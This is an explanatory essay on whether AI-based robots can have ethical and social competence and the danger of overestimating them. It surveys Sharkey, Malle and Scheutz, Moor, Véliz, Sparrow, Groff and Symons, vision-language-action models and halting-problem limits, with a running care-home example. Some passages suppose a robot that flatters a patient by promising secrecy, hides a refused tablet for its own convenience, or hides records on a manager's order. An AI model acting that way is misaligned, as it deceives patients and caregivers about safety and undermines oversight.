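# Overconfidence in the ethical and social abilities of AI-based robots

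## The two claims and the terms they use

A social robot is a machine with a body that interacts with people through speech, gesture or expression. Examples include Paro, which is shaped like a baby seal, and Pepper, a stylised humanoid. Nyholm and colleagues (2023) report in *Social Robots and Society* that schools and healthcare providers increasingly use such robots, for instance to help children practise creative thinking or to nudge people towards losing weight.

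Two claims about AI-based robots are often made together. The impossibility claim is that engineers cannot build a robot with full ethical and social competence, which means roughly the ability to see what a situation morally requires, read the people in it correctly and act accordingly. The danger claim is that people who trust robots as though they had that competence put themselves or others at risk.

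The pairing comes chiefly from *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, by Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, which appeared online in 2017 and in print in 2020. She reviewed robots whose builders had called them ethical and found that each worked only in a narrow setting. There seemed to her to be "an insurmountable gap" between these robots and human moral ability. This is weaker than the impossibility claim because it describes the state of the art at the time. About the future, she says only that robots are unlikely to understand complex social situations soon, and that nobody can prove this. She is firmer about the danger. Robots that look and behave as if they understood people encourage an illusion, and words like "ethical" and "humane" strengthen it. People may then let robots make decisions that call for a moral understanding they lack, such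 as when to restrain a child or what an older person needs. She concludes that people should keep robots out of such roles, and she bases this only on the present gap.

### How the claims relate

Suppose a care home leaves a robot in charge of a corridor at night because the manager believes it will detect distress, but it usually doesn't. Residents come to harm because the robot is less capable that night than the manager believes. This would be true even if engineers could close the gap in thirty years, so the danger claim can be true while the impossibility claim is false. If the impossibility claim were also true, no improvement to the robot could ever fully close the gap, and only a change in what people believe could.

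The impossibility of full competence also does not imply danger. If everybody knew what robots could not do and gave them work accordingly, robots could always fall short without anyone relying on them too much. The claim concerns only full competence, and a robot that never reaches it might still do every job it has as well as people expect.

A person can accept both claims, either one, or neither. Accepting both claims supports permanent limits on what robots may do, since waiting for better robots would not help. Someone who accepts the claim of danger but rejects the claim of impossibility will probably also want limits, but with a test that a future robot could pass. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, is close to this position. He told UAB Reporter (2026), the university's news service, that current AI systems lack moral competence but that "future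 AI systems might" have it, and he wants tests that could detect it.

One can also coherently think that full competence is out of reach and that this is mostly harmless. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Sharkey quotes, did not believe that a robot could be perfectly ethical in battle but was convinced that it could behave more ethically than human soldiers do. On this view, a robot should be compared with the person it replaces. Arkin fits the position only loosely, since he was denying perfection, a standard no human would meet either. The psychologist Bertram Malle of Brown University comes closest to rejecting both claims. He thinks that morally competent robots are a reasonable goal and could be trustworthy caretakers and educators, but even he does not say that existing robots are morally competent. None of these writers holds that people can safely treat present robots as fully competent.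 The remaining disagreement is about how common and how bad the danger is, and how long it will last.

### Agency, competence and performance

The impossibility claim could be about moral agency, moral competence or moral performance, and how plausible it looks depends heavily on which one is meant. Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to be answerable for what one does. Moral competence is the set of abilities that lets an agent recognise, judge, explain and act on moral norms across varied situations. Moral performance is giving the right answer or doing the right act in a given case, by whatever process. A robot programmed to hand back every dropped object performs well when it returns a wallet, but it lacks moral competence, because it would also return a knife dropped during a fight.

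The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the contrast between competence and performance to separate a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts this history and also describes a strong sense of moral competence that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current language models lack moral competence in this sense. But the strong sense makes agency part of competence, which makes the impossibility claim much easier to defend. If competence only means judging and acting well across situations, the claim becomes the strong prediction that engineers will never build a robot that can do this.

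An experiment on language models shows why good performance is weak evidence of competence. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine leading models in charge of simulated jobs that involved only software, not robot bodies. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a developing leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but the evidence favors acting at once. The researchers wrote each scenario at five levels of seriousness, in five wordings that kept every morally relevant fact the same, and ran each version 100 times. Changing only the wording changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. That is the largest shift they found, and it doesn't show how large a typical shift was. Still, both options in these scenarios were defensible, so a single run would have looked like acceptable performance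 whichever option the model chose.

Optimists also have evidence. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared marking schemes that people and leading models wrote for the moral analysis of cases. The models' schemes included 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones, and the paper concludes that critics have overstated the models' weakness. Neither this experiment nor the earlier one involved a robot. Their results are compatible, because a model can list the right considerations and still reach different verdicts when the wording changes.

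### Five elements of moral competence

Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University broke moral competence into parts that engineers might try to build. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, listed four components. A year later, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), they made vocabulary an element of its own, which gives five:

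1. A system of norms. Norms run from concrete rules (don't eat with your fingers) through principles (be polite to the elderly) up to values such as respect. Which of them apply, and which matter most, shifts with the setting, as between an office and a bathroom or a boss and a friend.
2. A moral vocabulary, with words for norms, for breaches of them and for responses to a breach: "fairness", "stealing", "forgiving".
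3. Moral cognition and affect, which covers detecting a breach and judging whoever committed it. In one of their examples Sharon leaves a shop with a T-shirt that she has not paid for, and about 75 percent of people take this to be intentional. On hearing that she was homeless and needed a shirt, an observer should become surer of it. On hearing that she forgot to take the shirt off in the fitting room, the observer should change their mind.
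4. Moral decision and action. Young children can spot many violations and still have trouble building the same norms into their own plans, so this is a separate ability from judging others.
5. Moral communication, such as explaining one's own conduct. Somebody who broke a norm on purpose has to offer reasons that justify it, and somebody who broke it by accident has to offer causes that excuse it. A robot would need to tell its intended actions from its accidents before it could do either.

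Malle and Scheutz leave consciousness and free will off the list to keep competence separate from agency. They also doubt that moral judgement requires emotion, though they expect that a robot that assigned blame in a flat voice would upset people. They allow for partial competence, such as a robot that judges well but decides badly. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides competence differently and includes the ability to recognise that one lacks the information to judge, which the five elements do not name separately.

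The list is not meant to define "true" moral competence. It describes what ordinary people expect of one another, so it is a useful standard for judging overconfidence. Malle and Scheutz hypothesize that people will treat a robot as a moral agent once they perceive in it a system of norms and any one of the other four elements. If they are right, people could credit a robot that talks well about right and wrong with judgement and self-control that nobody has observed in it.

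### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor of Dartmouth College sorted machines by how ethics enters their workings. The examples below come from his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

| Kind | What makes it one | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
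| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built ethical considerations, usually safety or security, into it | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information about varied situations and resolves conflicts between principles | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots with their three laws; Moor knew of no real one |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

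Moor thought that full ethical agents were unlikely in the foreseeable future, "if at all", and that this hardly mattered. A chess program can win without being conscious, and a robot that distributed supplies after a hurricane might need only limited competence, where "well enough may be all that's needed". This makes it hard to argue from the impossibility claim to a ban on particular uses, since showing that robots can never be full ethical agents doesn't establish how good an explicit ethical agent would have to be for a given job.

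His proposed test is less convincing now. Because humans disagree about ethics, he preferred to ask a robot to justify its decisions rather than compare them with human ones. If its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, that would show it was competent in the area. But a language model trained on human writing can persuasively justify a choice that depended on how the question was worded. Libert and colleagues cite other researchers who call this the "facsimile problem", meaning that a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

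### Overestimation as a number

To study the danger claim one needs a quantity. Take a stated task, and subtract the robot's actual success rate from the rate that somebody expects:

overestimation = expected success rate − actual success rate

If a nurse expects a robot to bring the right medicine 98 times in 100 and it does so 90 times, she overestimates it by 8 percentage points. The impossibility claim is that, for some tasks, the actual success rate cannot exceed a certain limit. The danger claim is about the difference between the expected and actual rates, and the consequences of that difference.

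The task has to be stated because "being ethical" has no success rate. Even then, people may dispute what counts as success (should the robot press a patient who refuses the medicine?), so the success rate depends on whose standard one uses. Averages can also mislead, because the nurse could be right about the robot overall but badly wrong about emergencies, which are rare but would cause most of the harm.

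The person who overestimates a robot may be the user who talks to it, a bystander who steps in front of it, the deployer who gave it its role, or the developer who built it. A deployer's error can affect everyone in the building, including people who never trusted the robot themselves. One group can also overestimate a robot while another does not. According to Nyholm and colleagues, critics of Hanson Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Sophia, object that the robot is presented as having far more advanced AI than it has. An audience that believes such a presentation overestimates the robot, though its makers may know its limits.

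Overestimation also differs from anthropomorphism, which means attributing human mental states or abilities to something that is not human. A child who calls her teddy bear sad is anthropomorphising it, but she does not expect the bear to act on its sadness.

The number is negative when people expect less of a robot than it delivers. This error can also do harm, for example when a person ignores a sound warning from a machine. *A moral Turing test* describes experiments in which participants were less likely to agree with a moral judgement if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. The experiments used texts rather than robots and measured agreement, not expected success rates, so the result may indicate underestimation but does not measure it.

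### How a language-model robot turns images and words into movement

A language-model robot gets its speech or plans from a large language model. In some of these robots the model only produces speech, while in others it also controls the body, usually through a vision-language-action model. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) calls this type of model the leading approach for handling objects.

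An encoder first converts the camera images into tokens, the numerical units that a language model also uses to represent pieces of text. The language-model core processes these image tokens together with the instruction, such as "move the cup next to the laptop", and often data on the robot's own state. A decoder then turns the result into a short run of motor commands, called an action chunk. In the notation of *FoveaVLA* (2026), the whole system is a policy π(Aₜ | oₜ, ℓ) that takes the observation oₜ and the instruction ℓ and yields the chunk Aₜ = (aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H), which covers the next H control steps. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new images and repeats the cycle. π0, a well-known model of this kind, starts a new cycle every half second and needs at most a tenth of a second for the computation.

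Designs differ mostly in how they turn a model's output into movement. RT-2 and OpenVLA, two of the models that *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) surveys, divide continuous movement into tokens, so they predict a motion much as they would predict a word. Others, as *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) explains, use a specialised decoder that outputs smooth trajectories. In two-part systems, which *VLAMotor* (2026) calls hierarchical, a planner splits the task into basic actions and a separate policy converts each into motor commands. Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes such a system, with one model for reasoning about the physical world and another for action. In its predecessor, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a vision-language model also controlled robots by writing code.

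Developers usually train such a model by taking one that has already learned from images and text, adding a part that produces actions, and training the result to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. During this training, nobody writes a rule for the patient who refuses her tablets. How the robot responds to her depends on the text and images, the demonstrations, and any instructions or filters the developer has added.

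Programmers chose the preferences by which each robot in the early arguments ranked its options, so Sharkey could reasonably say that one can usually identify such a robot's limits without testing it. For example, nobody would expect a robot programmed to stop other robots from falling into a hole to help one that was running out of energy. Sharkey also discussed proposals to train robots, including Malle's suggestion that they learn norms from novels, conversations and films with human feedback, but found very few attempts to carry them out. Language models have since learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is fairly close to Malle's suggestion, but this does not show that they learned the norms.

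Her evidence about narrow scope therefore applies poorly to the newer machines, and her remark about testing applies even less well. A language-model robot will take any sentence as an instruction, even one very unlike anything in its demonstrations, and no programmer's list of rules shows where its ability stops. People can now find out the actual success rate in the formula only by trial, and a robot that answers fluently encourages them to overestimate it.

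## Philosophical arguments that robots cannot be moral

Philosophers have argued in four main ways that robots cannot be moral. Some argue that morality requires feeling and that robots feel nothing. Others hold that a robot can do the right thing but never for the right reasons. Aristotelians argue that engineers can neither program nor train practical wisdom, the skill of seeing what a particular situation morally requires. Still others argue that robots depend on people, because a robot's conduct always goes back to rules that people supplied.

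A philosophical argument that robots cannot be moral might show only that they are not moral agents, or it might also show that they will behave badly. Moral agency and good behaviour are separate, since a cash machine deserves no credit for honesty but almost always pays out the right amount, and many people are moral agents and behave terribly. A care home manager deciding whom to blame after an accident needs to know whether the robot is a moral agent, but to judge whether her residents are safe, she needs to know how it will behave.

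Suppose a robot brings Helen, who is 81 and lucid, her evening blood pressure tablet, and she refuses it. She says the tablets make her dizzy and asks the robot not to tell anyone, because last time the nurse rang her daughter. Respect for Helen's choice counts against reporting the refusal, and her safety counts in favour. Sharkey reports that Susan and Michael Anderson have programmed a small humanoid robot to make a simpler version of this choice. Suppose also that an experienced nurse would want the robot to report the refusal tonight, since dizziness can lead to a fall and a doctor can change the drug. The nurse would want the robot to tell Helen before it reports the refusal, and to pass on her wish about her daughter.

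### Feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives a full version of the argument from feeling. Put as steps, it runs:

1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons and can answer for what it does.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain values anything.
4. Robots feel neither.
5. So robots are not moral agents.

Véliz's argument depends mostly on step 3, which she supports with a thought experiment. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences. A moral zombie would act just as human moral agents do, including giving to charity and betraying its friends, but it would never have felt pain or remorse. If it were standing on a woman's foot and she asked it to stop because it hurt, it would step off. Véliz doubts that it would be responding to her reason, because it has no idea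 what hurting is. She thinks that values could only be items on a list with numbers attached for such a being. Véliz doesn't require moral agents to have had the same experiences as the people they respond to, since someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour because they know other kinds of pain.

She is more guarded about step 4. She admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but says she can't prove it of rocks either, and she puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks machines feel. She thinks a machine that did feel would probably need a body like ours, and possibly a biological one.

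According to Sharkey's summary, the philosopher Patricia Churchland holds that morality in mammals grew out of the brain chemistry of attachment. A mammal feels awful when something threatens it, and bonding extends that feeling to its young and its kin. The pleasure of belonging and the pain of exclusion then teach it the standards of its group. Sharkey infers that robots, which have no living body to look after, can't care about themselves and so have no concern that could extend to anyone else. But Churchland's account explains how mammals came to care, and it leaves open whether something else could come to care in a different way. Sharkey uses it as a reason for scepticism and doesn't claim that it is a proof.

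The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Sharkey also discusses, thinks that people can judge, develop and act morally without empathy, which he considers a weak and biased motive. Psychopaths are the usual counterexample, since they lack empathy and reason poorly about morality. Prinz points out that they also feel little guilt and are indifferent to punishment, so their case doesn't show that a lack of empathy causes their poor moral reasoning. But he still thinks that morality requires other emotions, such as anger and disapproval, so his view does very little to support the idea that robots can be moral.

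Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders reject the requirement. They argue that whether something counts as a moral agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. An observer who considers only what Helen's robot does sees something that acts without direct human control and causes good or harm. At that level the robot can be a moral agent, and they call the result "mind-less morality". They also distinguish accountability from responsibility, which people usually treat as the same thing. An agent is accountable for any good or evil it causes, but it is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Véliz replies that a tornado also moves without human help. She argues that calling something a moral agent already implies that it can deserve praise or blame, so accountability without responsibility isn't moral agency.

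Much of this disagreement seems to be about the meaning of a word. Both sides could accept that the robot was the source of the report about Helen and felt nothing when sending it. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller, whom Sharkey finds persuasive here, say there is no fact to discover about whether computers are moral agents. They argue that the two sides disagree because one wants to vindicate computer modelling of the mind and the other wants to keep developers and owners responsible for what they make.

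A more recent reply accepts that bodies matter and treats this as an engineering problem. *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* (2026) describes foundation models, the large pre-trained models behind today's language-model robots, as disembodied and "ethically agnostic", however much they absorb in training. It proposes that a robot could instead develop ethical conduct somewhat as a child does, by acting in the world and learning among people. Such a robot would run on chips that imitate networks of neurons, and perhaps one day on brain tissue grown in a laboratory. If this worked, it would refute the claim that no robot can ever be moral, but not the claim that present robots cannot be. So far it is a working hypothesis in an opinion article, and no robot has acquired ethics this way. Véliz could still ask whether such a robot felt anything,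 since a childlike education wouldn't settle that.

Even if the argument from feeling is sound, it doesn't follow that robots will behave badly. The moral zombie in Véliz's own thought experiment behaves exactly like a human being by definition, so her conclusion would apply equally to a robot that handled Helen perfectly every night.

Véliz does think real robots will sometimes go wrong, but for a separate reason. Programmers can't give a robot morality itself, so they give it a stand-in, such as "do not make people cry". The robot then refuses to vaccinate a child. The programmers can add an exception for vaccinations, but the robot is still following the stand-in, and it will fail again in the next case nobody thought of. This argument is about instructions rather than feelings, so someone who thinks feelings are irrelevant to morality could still accept it.

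A robot's lack of feelings leads to bad behaviour only if feelings are what make agents notice harm or hold back from it, which is a psychological claim. The human rights lawyer Bonnie Docherty argues that people refrain from unjustified killing in war partly because they feel the weight of it, and that robots lack this restraint. Ronald Arkin listed the absence of emotion among the advantages of military robots, since emotions can distort a soldier's judgement. Each could be right about different situations. Helen's robot won't feel sorry for her, but it also won't be curt with her for refusing a third time in one week.

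### Right reasons

Even if the robot reports the refusal exactly as the nurse would want, one can ask why it did so. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, base an objection to autonomous weapons on this question:

1. Acting rightly requires acting for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent has to take something as a reason. On one theory this means believing that it counts in favour of the act. On another, it means that the consideration stands out when the agent thinks about the act.
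3. A machine can do neither.
4. So a machine doesn't act rightly, even when it does what a good agent would have done.

Purves and colleagues compare using autonomous weapons to a national policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to war, which most people would find objectionable even if the sociopaths obeyed every order. They argue that there is always a moral reason against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but that other reasons can outweigh it, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They consider a landmine that could tell combatants from civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. They still think it would be morally better than an ordinary mine because it would spare civilians.

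The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of ethical decisions. *Why machines cannot be moral* tells a story about Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma. Zack is a moral philosopher who has argued all his life for doing what is best for the greatest number. If the doctors stop treating him, his organs will save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam can't decide, so he installs an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists with great accuracy. He does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

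Sparrow hopes most people will feel that Adam has gone badly wrong. Yet nobody objects when Brian uses an app to calculate his mortgage payments or when Charles lets a mechanic diagnose his car. If the advice turns out to be mistaken, Brian and Charles can tell themselves that they chose sensibly. Adam can't, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision, not the app's. Only Adam can make the decision about his father, whereas anyone could do Brian's calculation for him.

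Sparrow argues that an ethical decision is always a decision for a particular individual, who could come to feel remorse about it. We can credit a being with remorse only if we can tell its real remorse from pretence, which we do through faces, bodies and a shared life. Machines lack these, so Sparrow concludes that no decision is ever an ethical decision for a machine, and that the people who design or use it make all the ethical decisions.

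Sparrow makes a related point about advice, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita. The same sentence can be profound when a wise person says it and banal when printed on a tea towel. A nurse whose own mother died after a fall might say to Helen, "Please let me tell the doctor." She stands behind those words in a way that the robot can't, even if it uses the same ones. Sparrow's view implies that Helen could reasonably listen to the nurse differently.

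Sparrow concludes that the ethical burden stays with people. Where the stakes are high and nobody can foresee what a robot will face, he sees a strong reason not to use it. His argument does not imply that the robot will choose badly, and he grants that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences and can show people more or less respect.

The weakest part of Sparrow's case is the claim that machines will *never* be moral. He mostly writes about the foreseeable future, though he adds that he struggles to imagine this ever changing. But he also suggests that if we had come to accept something as one of us because of its expressions and daily life, it might no longer be clear that it was a machine. If so, "machines cannot be moral" would be partly true by definition, because a robot that became moral might no longer count as a machine.

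John Sullins, a philosopher who has written a good deal about robots, sets the bar far lower. By his account, as Sharkey reports it, a robot is a moral agent if it meets three conditions:

- It is autonomous, in the practical sense that no person directly controls it.
- Its behaviour is intentional, in that it is so complex that observers have to explain it by a disposition or intention to do good or harm.
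- It is in a position of responsibility, in that its behaviour makes sense only if one assumes that it has a responsibility to somebody.

Helen's robot might well meet Sullins's conditions. It works through the night without supervision. The natural explanation for its conduct is that it is trying to keep her safe, which is hard to make sense of unless we assume it has a duty to look after her. But a robot that concealed refusals in order to keep the residents happy could also meet the conditions. Meeting them is therefore no better evidence of good behaviour than failing them. Sullins did not regard existing robots as the moral equals of humans.

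### Practical wisdom

Aristotle distinguished people with good habits from people who are also wise. Good habits lead a person to want the right things and to react well in familiar situations. Practical wisdom, which he called phronesis, is what tells a person how to act when the situation is unfamiliar, when a rule ought to give way, or when two principles conflict. Good character and practical wisdom together make up what scholars call full moral virtue. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that a machine could at best acquire the habits:

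1. Full moral virtue requires practical wisdom.
2. Practical wisdom does not consist in rules, or in regular links between kinds of situation and kinds of response.
3. A machine acts only on rules that people gave it or on patterns in its training data.
4. So no machine has full moral virtue.

They allow, for the sake of argument, that a machine could become as good as a nice teenager, who means well and usually does well but can't yet judge hard cases. They borrow this comparison from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse and say that even reaching that level would be a remarkable achievement.

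Groff and Symons defend the second premise by arguing that practical situations are particular and keep changing. The only rule that covers all of them is "do what the wise person would do", which is no use to a programmer. They also argue that training a system on examples leads to a regress. If engineers train it on examples of respect for persons and examples of fairness, something has to determine which principle governs a case where they conflict. A further set of examples could do that, but then something has to determine how to rank what the system learned from those. In another of their cases, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, then gets the chance to see Primus, a band they have wanted to see all their life, in another town. Some adults would forgive the broken promise, while a teenager might insist that a promise is a promise. Groff and Symons expect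 a machine to be no better than the teenager at ranking the promise against the concert.

Helen's refusal raises the same kind of problem, because "report every refusal", "respect a lucid person's choices" and "keep confidences" can't all be followed. The nurse sees that the dizziness is what matters tonight and that the request about the daughter is easy to honour. A robot at the teenager's level might notify everyone on the contact list because the procedure requires it.

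Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, defended a related view of skill. *Skillful coping with and through technologies* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) explains that Dreyfus thought rules were for beginners, like training wheels on a bicycle. In his view, an expert pilot responds to the situation without consulting rules, and a practically wise person similarly just sees what to do. But this claim is about how experts produce their performance. Dreyfus allowed that scientists might use rules to describe a skilled performance from outside, for instance to build a robot, even though the rules played no part in the skill. If so, a robot could work quite differently from a wise person and still make the same choices.

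Groff and Symons have to deny that this is ever possible. They think there is no rule for wise action, not even one too long to write down. They acknowledge that anyone who believes in practical wisdom must give up the widely held view that whatever happens comes down to regular sequences of events, deterministic or probabilistic. Many scientifically minded readers will probably disagree with them here. If a nurse's brain follows regular laws, then so does her wise decision about Helen, and it becomes much harder to contrast her with the machine. Groff and Symons also say that little of their case will be conclusive for Kantians or utilitarians, who don't need the distinction between the nice teenager and the wise adult.

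This argument concerns behaviour more directly than the others do, because practical wisdom partly means doing the right thing. If no machine has practical wisdom, machines will lack an ability that some situations require. Groff and Symons therefore think that machines at the teenager's level should not make complex, high-risk decisions in combat and medicine.

But Groff and Symons don't say how often a robot would fail. Mathematicians have proved that there are questions no program can answer, but this argument doesn't rely on such a proof. Groff and Symons accept that good habits are enough in many situations, and that people without wisdom sometimes do the right thing by luck. A robot without practical wisdom could therefore still deal correctly with Helen's refusal and nearly every other one in the building. People often lack practical wisdom too. This kind of deliberation is hard even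 for adults, and Groff and Symons add that on Aristotle's view, people who are busy or distracted may not manage it. Many night nurses are busy or distracted, and the argument leaves open whether a robot would do worse than they do.

Constantinescu and Crisp (2022) hold that AI systems lack more than wisdom. In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtuous person does the right thing, with the right feelings and in the right way. They argue that an AI system can behave as a virtuous person would but cannot be virtuous, because it has no character to act from and no right reasons for acting. They limit this claim to current technology and accept that AI might be virtuous in some distant future. It would then perhaps have to set its own priorities and weigh its own goals and happiness against other people's, and a system that could do that could also turn out vicious. Moral agency might therefore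 not make robots safer. For example, a robot with interests of its own might keep quiet about Helen's tablet to save itself trouble, a temptation that present robots don't have.

Sullins offers the main constructive reply in *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*. He agrees with the critics about what is at stake, arguing that the project of bringing social robots into daily life will fail unless designers solve the problem of artificial practical wisdom. Each important situation comes only once in a person's life, so past cases are never quite enough to settle what to do. Sullins calls the barrier insurmountable if practical wisdom is real and robots can't acquire it through programming or past experience. He looks for a way around it in the work of the American pragmatist John Dewey, who tried to explain practical wisdom as part of nature. If Dewey succeeded, agents other than humans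 could have it, possibly including robots. That is a reason not to call the barrier permanent, but it doesn't give engineers a method for overcoming it. Groff and Symons answer that no string of code works the way practical wisdom does.

### Dependence on people

Deborah Johnson set out the argument from dependence in 2006, in *Computer systems: moral entities but not moral agents*. In Sharkey's summary it comes to this:

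1. A moral agent is free to act on intentions of its own.
2. What a computer system does always involves the intentions of the people who made and used it.
3. So a computer system is not a moral agent.

Johnson gives the example of a landmine. It may explode years after the people who designed and laid it have gone, but it is there only because of them, and they are responsible for what it does. Even if a more advanced device assessed the situation before deciding whether to explode, people would still have helped make the rules by which it decided. Johnson concludes that the artefact, its designer and its user together make up a moral entity that others can judge, and does not treat the device as morally neutral.

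In 2014, Patrick Hew made the argument more precise by proposing that an artificial agent can deserve praise only if its rules for behaviour and the mechanisms that supply those rules do not come entirely from outside humans. The condition includes mechanisms because a machine that learns its own rules from data still does so by a procedure that people gave it. Hew thought that no foreseeable technology would meet the condition, including machine learning and simulated evolution.

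On this view, the developer and the care home deserve the credit if the robot handles Helen's refusal well, and the blame if it rings her daughter. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) says that most critics who have considered the matter think a human being must always be responsible, citing Johnson and Véliz. Véliz also worries that calling robots agents would let the responsible people escape blame, which is a danger but not evidence about whether robots are agents.

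One reply is that people get their rules from outside too. Helen's nurse learned hers from parents, teachers and a hospital, and she didn't design the brain that learned them. A defender of Johnson or Hew can answer that no human designed her brain, or that she can now examine what she was taught and reject some of it. The second answer is better, since it is hard to see why having a designer should matter so much in itself. But that answer makes dependence a matter of degree. Peter Asaro, another philosopher whom Sharkey discusses, proposed such a scale, running from machines that choose at random, through machines that follow or learn moral principles, to machines that evolve their own ethical system. He still required more for full moral autonomy, including consciousness, the ability to feel pain or fear death, and reflection on one's own ethical system.

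James Moor replied that nobody can be certain that future machines will lack consciousness, intentionality and free will. This weakens the claim that robots can never be moral, though it gives no reason to expect machines with these properties. It has less force against Hew, Sparrow, and Constantinescu and Crisp, who all tie their conclusions at least partly to present or foreseeable technology, than against Groff and Symons, who argue that the obstacle is one of principle.

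Depending on people does not by itself affect how well a robot behaves. A robot that got all its rules from an excellent nurse would depend on people completely and might treat Helen very well.

A robot's dependence on the people in charge of it does matter in one kind of case, when they give it an immoral command. Andreas Matthias complained that Arkin's proposed system for military robots had no way to question or refuse a command, whereas a soldier can refuse an immoral one. Suppose the manager tells Helen's robot to stop recording refusals until an inspection is over. A nurse might disobey, but a robot that takes all its rules from the manager will not. So a dependent robot will behave about as well or as badly as the people in charge of it.

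### Where trained language models strain the premises

Johnson, Hew, Véliz and Sparrow all wrote before language-model chatbots became widespread, and Groff and Symons could discuss only early ones. Some of their premises remain more plausible than others.

Véliz's 2021 remark that an algorithm can only be programmed, not persuaded with good reasons, is out of date. People now give language models reasons in plain words all the time, and the output changes. If Helen says that she fainted yesterday, a language-model robot may well change its decision about reporting, though nobody wrote code about fainting. Véliz could answer that the words are merely another input, since nothing matters to the robot. That may be right, but her argument then depends entirely on step 3, which her remark about algorithms no longer supports.

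Her example of the stand-in is also out of date. Developers of language models don't write "do not make people cry" and then add exceptions one at a time, and a model trained on text about vaccination is unlikely to get the case of the crying child wrong. A similar worry still applies, because developers commonly train these models to give answers that people rate highly, and a high rating is itself a stand-in for a good answer. A robot trained this way might promise Helen to keep her secret because people tend to like agreeable replies.

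Language models also challenge the third premise of Groff and Symons, that a machine acts only on rules or on patterns in its training data. The premise is still roughly true as a description, but the patterns a language model learns are rich enough for it to respond sensibly to a combination of circumstances that appears nowhere in the data. Relying on patterns therefore no longer limits a machine to routine cases. Their remaining claim, that machines can't weigh competing principles in a non-arbitrary way, is testable, and the early results are mixed. Leading models name most of the considerations that people do, but Libert and colleagues could reverse a model's choice by changing only the wording, which suggests that the choice was close to arbitrary.

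The argument from dependence is harder to apply to a language-model robot, but it still holds. The robot's developers can't predict exactly what it will do about a refused tablet, whereas the makers of Johnson's landmine knew when it would go off. Developers also train language models to turn down some requests, so the robot might refuse the manager who wants the records hidden. Still, people chose the data, the training procedure and the kinds of request to refuse. Hew's clause about mechanisms covers this situation, so on his condition the robot deserves no praise. In practice, though, the looser the connection between what the developers intended and what the robot does, the harder it is to say which of them should answer for it.

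The premises about feeling, living bodies and remorse still stand, because they don't depend on how well a machine performs. If anything, language models show how little fluent speech can settle about them. Sullins's second condition looked demanding when robots were clumsy, but a robot with a language model now meets it easily. The next morning, it might apologize to Helen for breaking her confidence as well as any nurse could. Sparrow argued that no amount of output from a machine could remove the doubt about whether that output reflects anything inside the machine. A model that has learned from countless human apologies could produce this one whether or not it felt sorry.

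## Mathematical limits on moral decision-making by machines

Some critics of moral machines base their arguments on mathematical proofs from the theory of computation, which studies what programs can do and how long they take. No program can answer some questions correctly every time, and answering others would take too long to be practical. Some behaviour may also be too hard for any program to learn from examples. These results are certain if their assumptions hold, so most of the disagreement is about whether the assumptions fit a real robot, such as one in a care home.

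### Undecidable questions

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe a case in which a robot can't always tell which of two acts is right, even though one clearly is, nothing happens by chance and all the information is available. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch. On a certain date, or after a certain sequence of signals, the software might send a trolley onto a track where people are working. She hands over the source code, and a robot detains her while it checks. The robot should release her if the code can never send a trolley at the workers, and otherwise keep her in custody.

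No robot can get this right for every program she might have written. The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose one could, and call it H. Someone could then write a program D that takes any program's code and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If H predicts that it stops, D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. When D is run on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H can't exist.

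The argument about harm then takes four steps:

1. Take any program P and any input x.
2. Write switch software that runs P on x and sends the trolley at the workers only if P stops.
3. This software is harmful if P halts on x, and harmless if it doesn't.
4. A robot that always recognised harmful software would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

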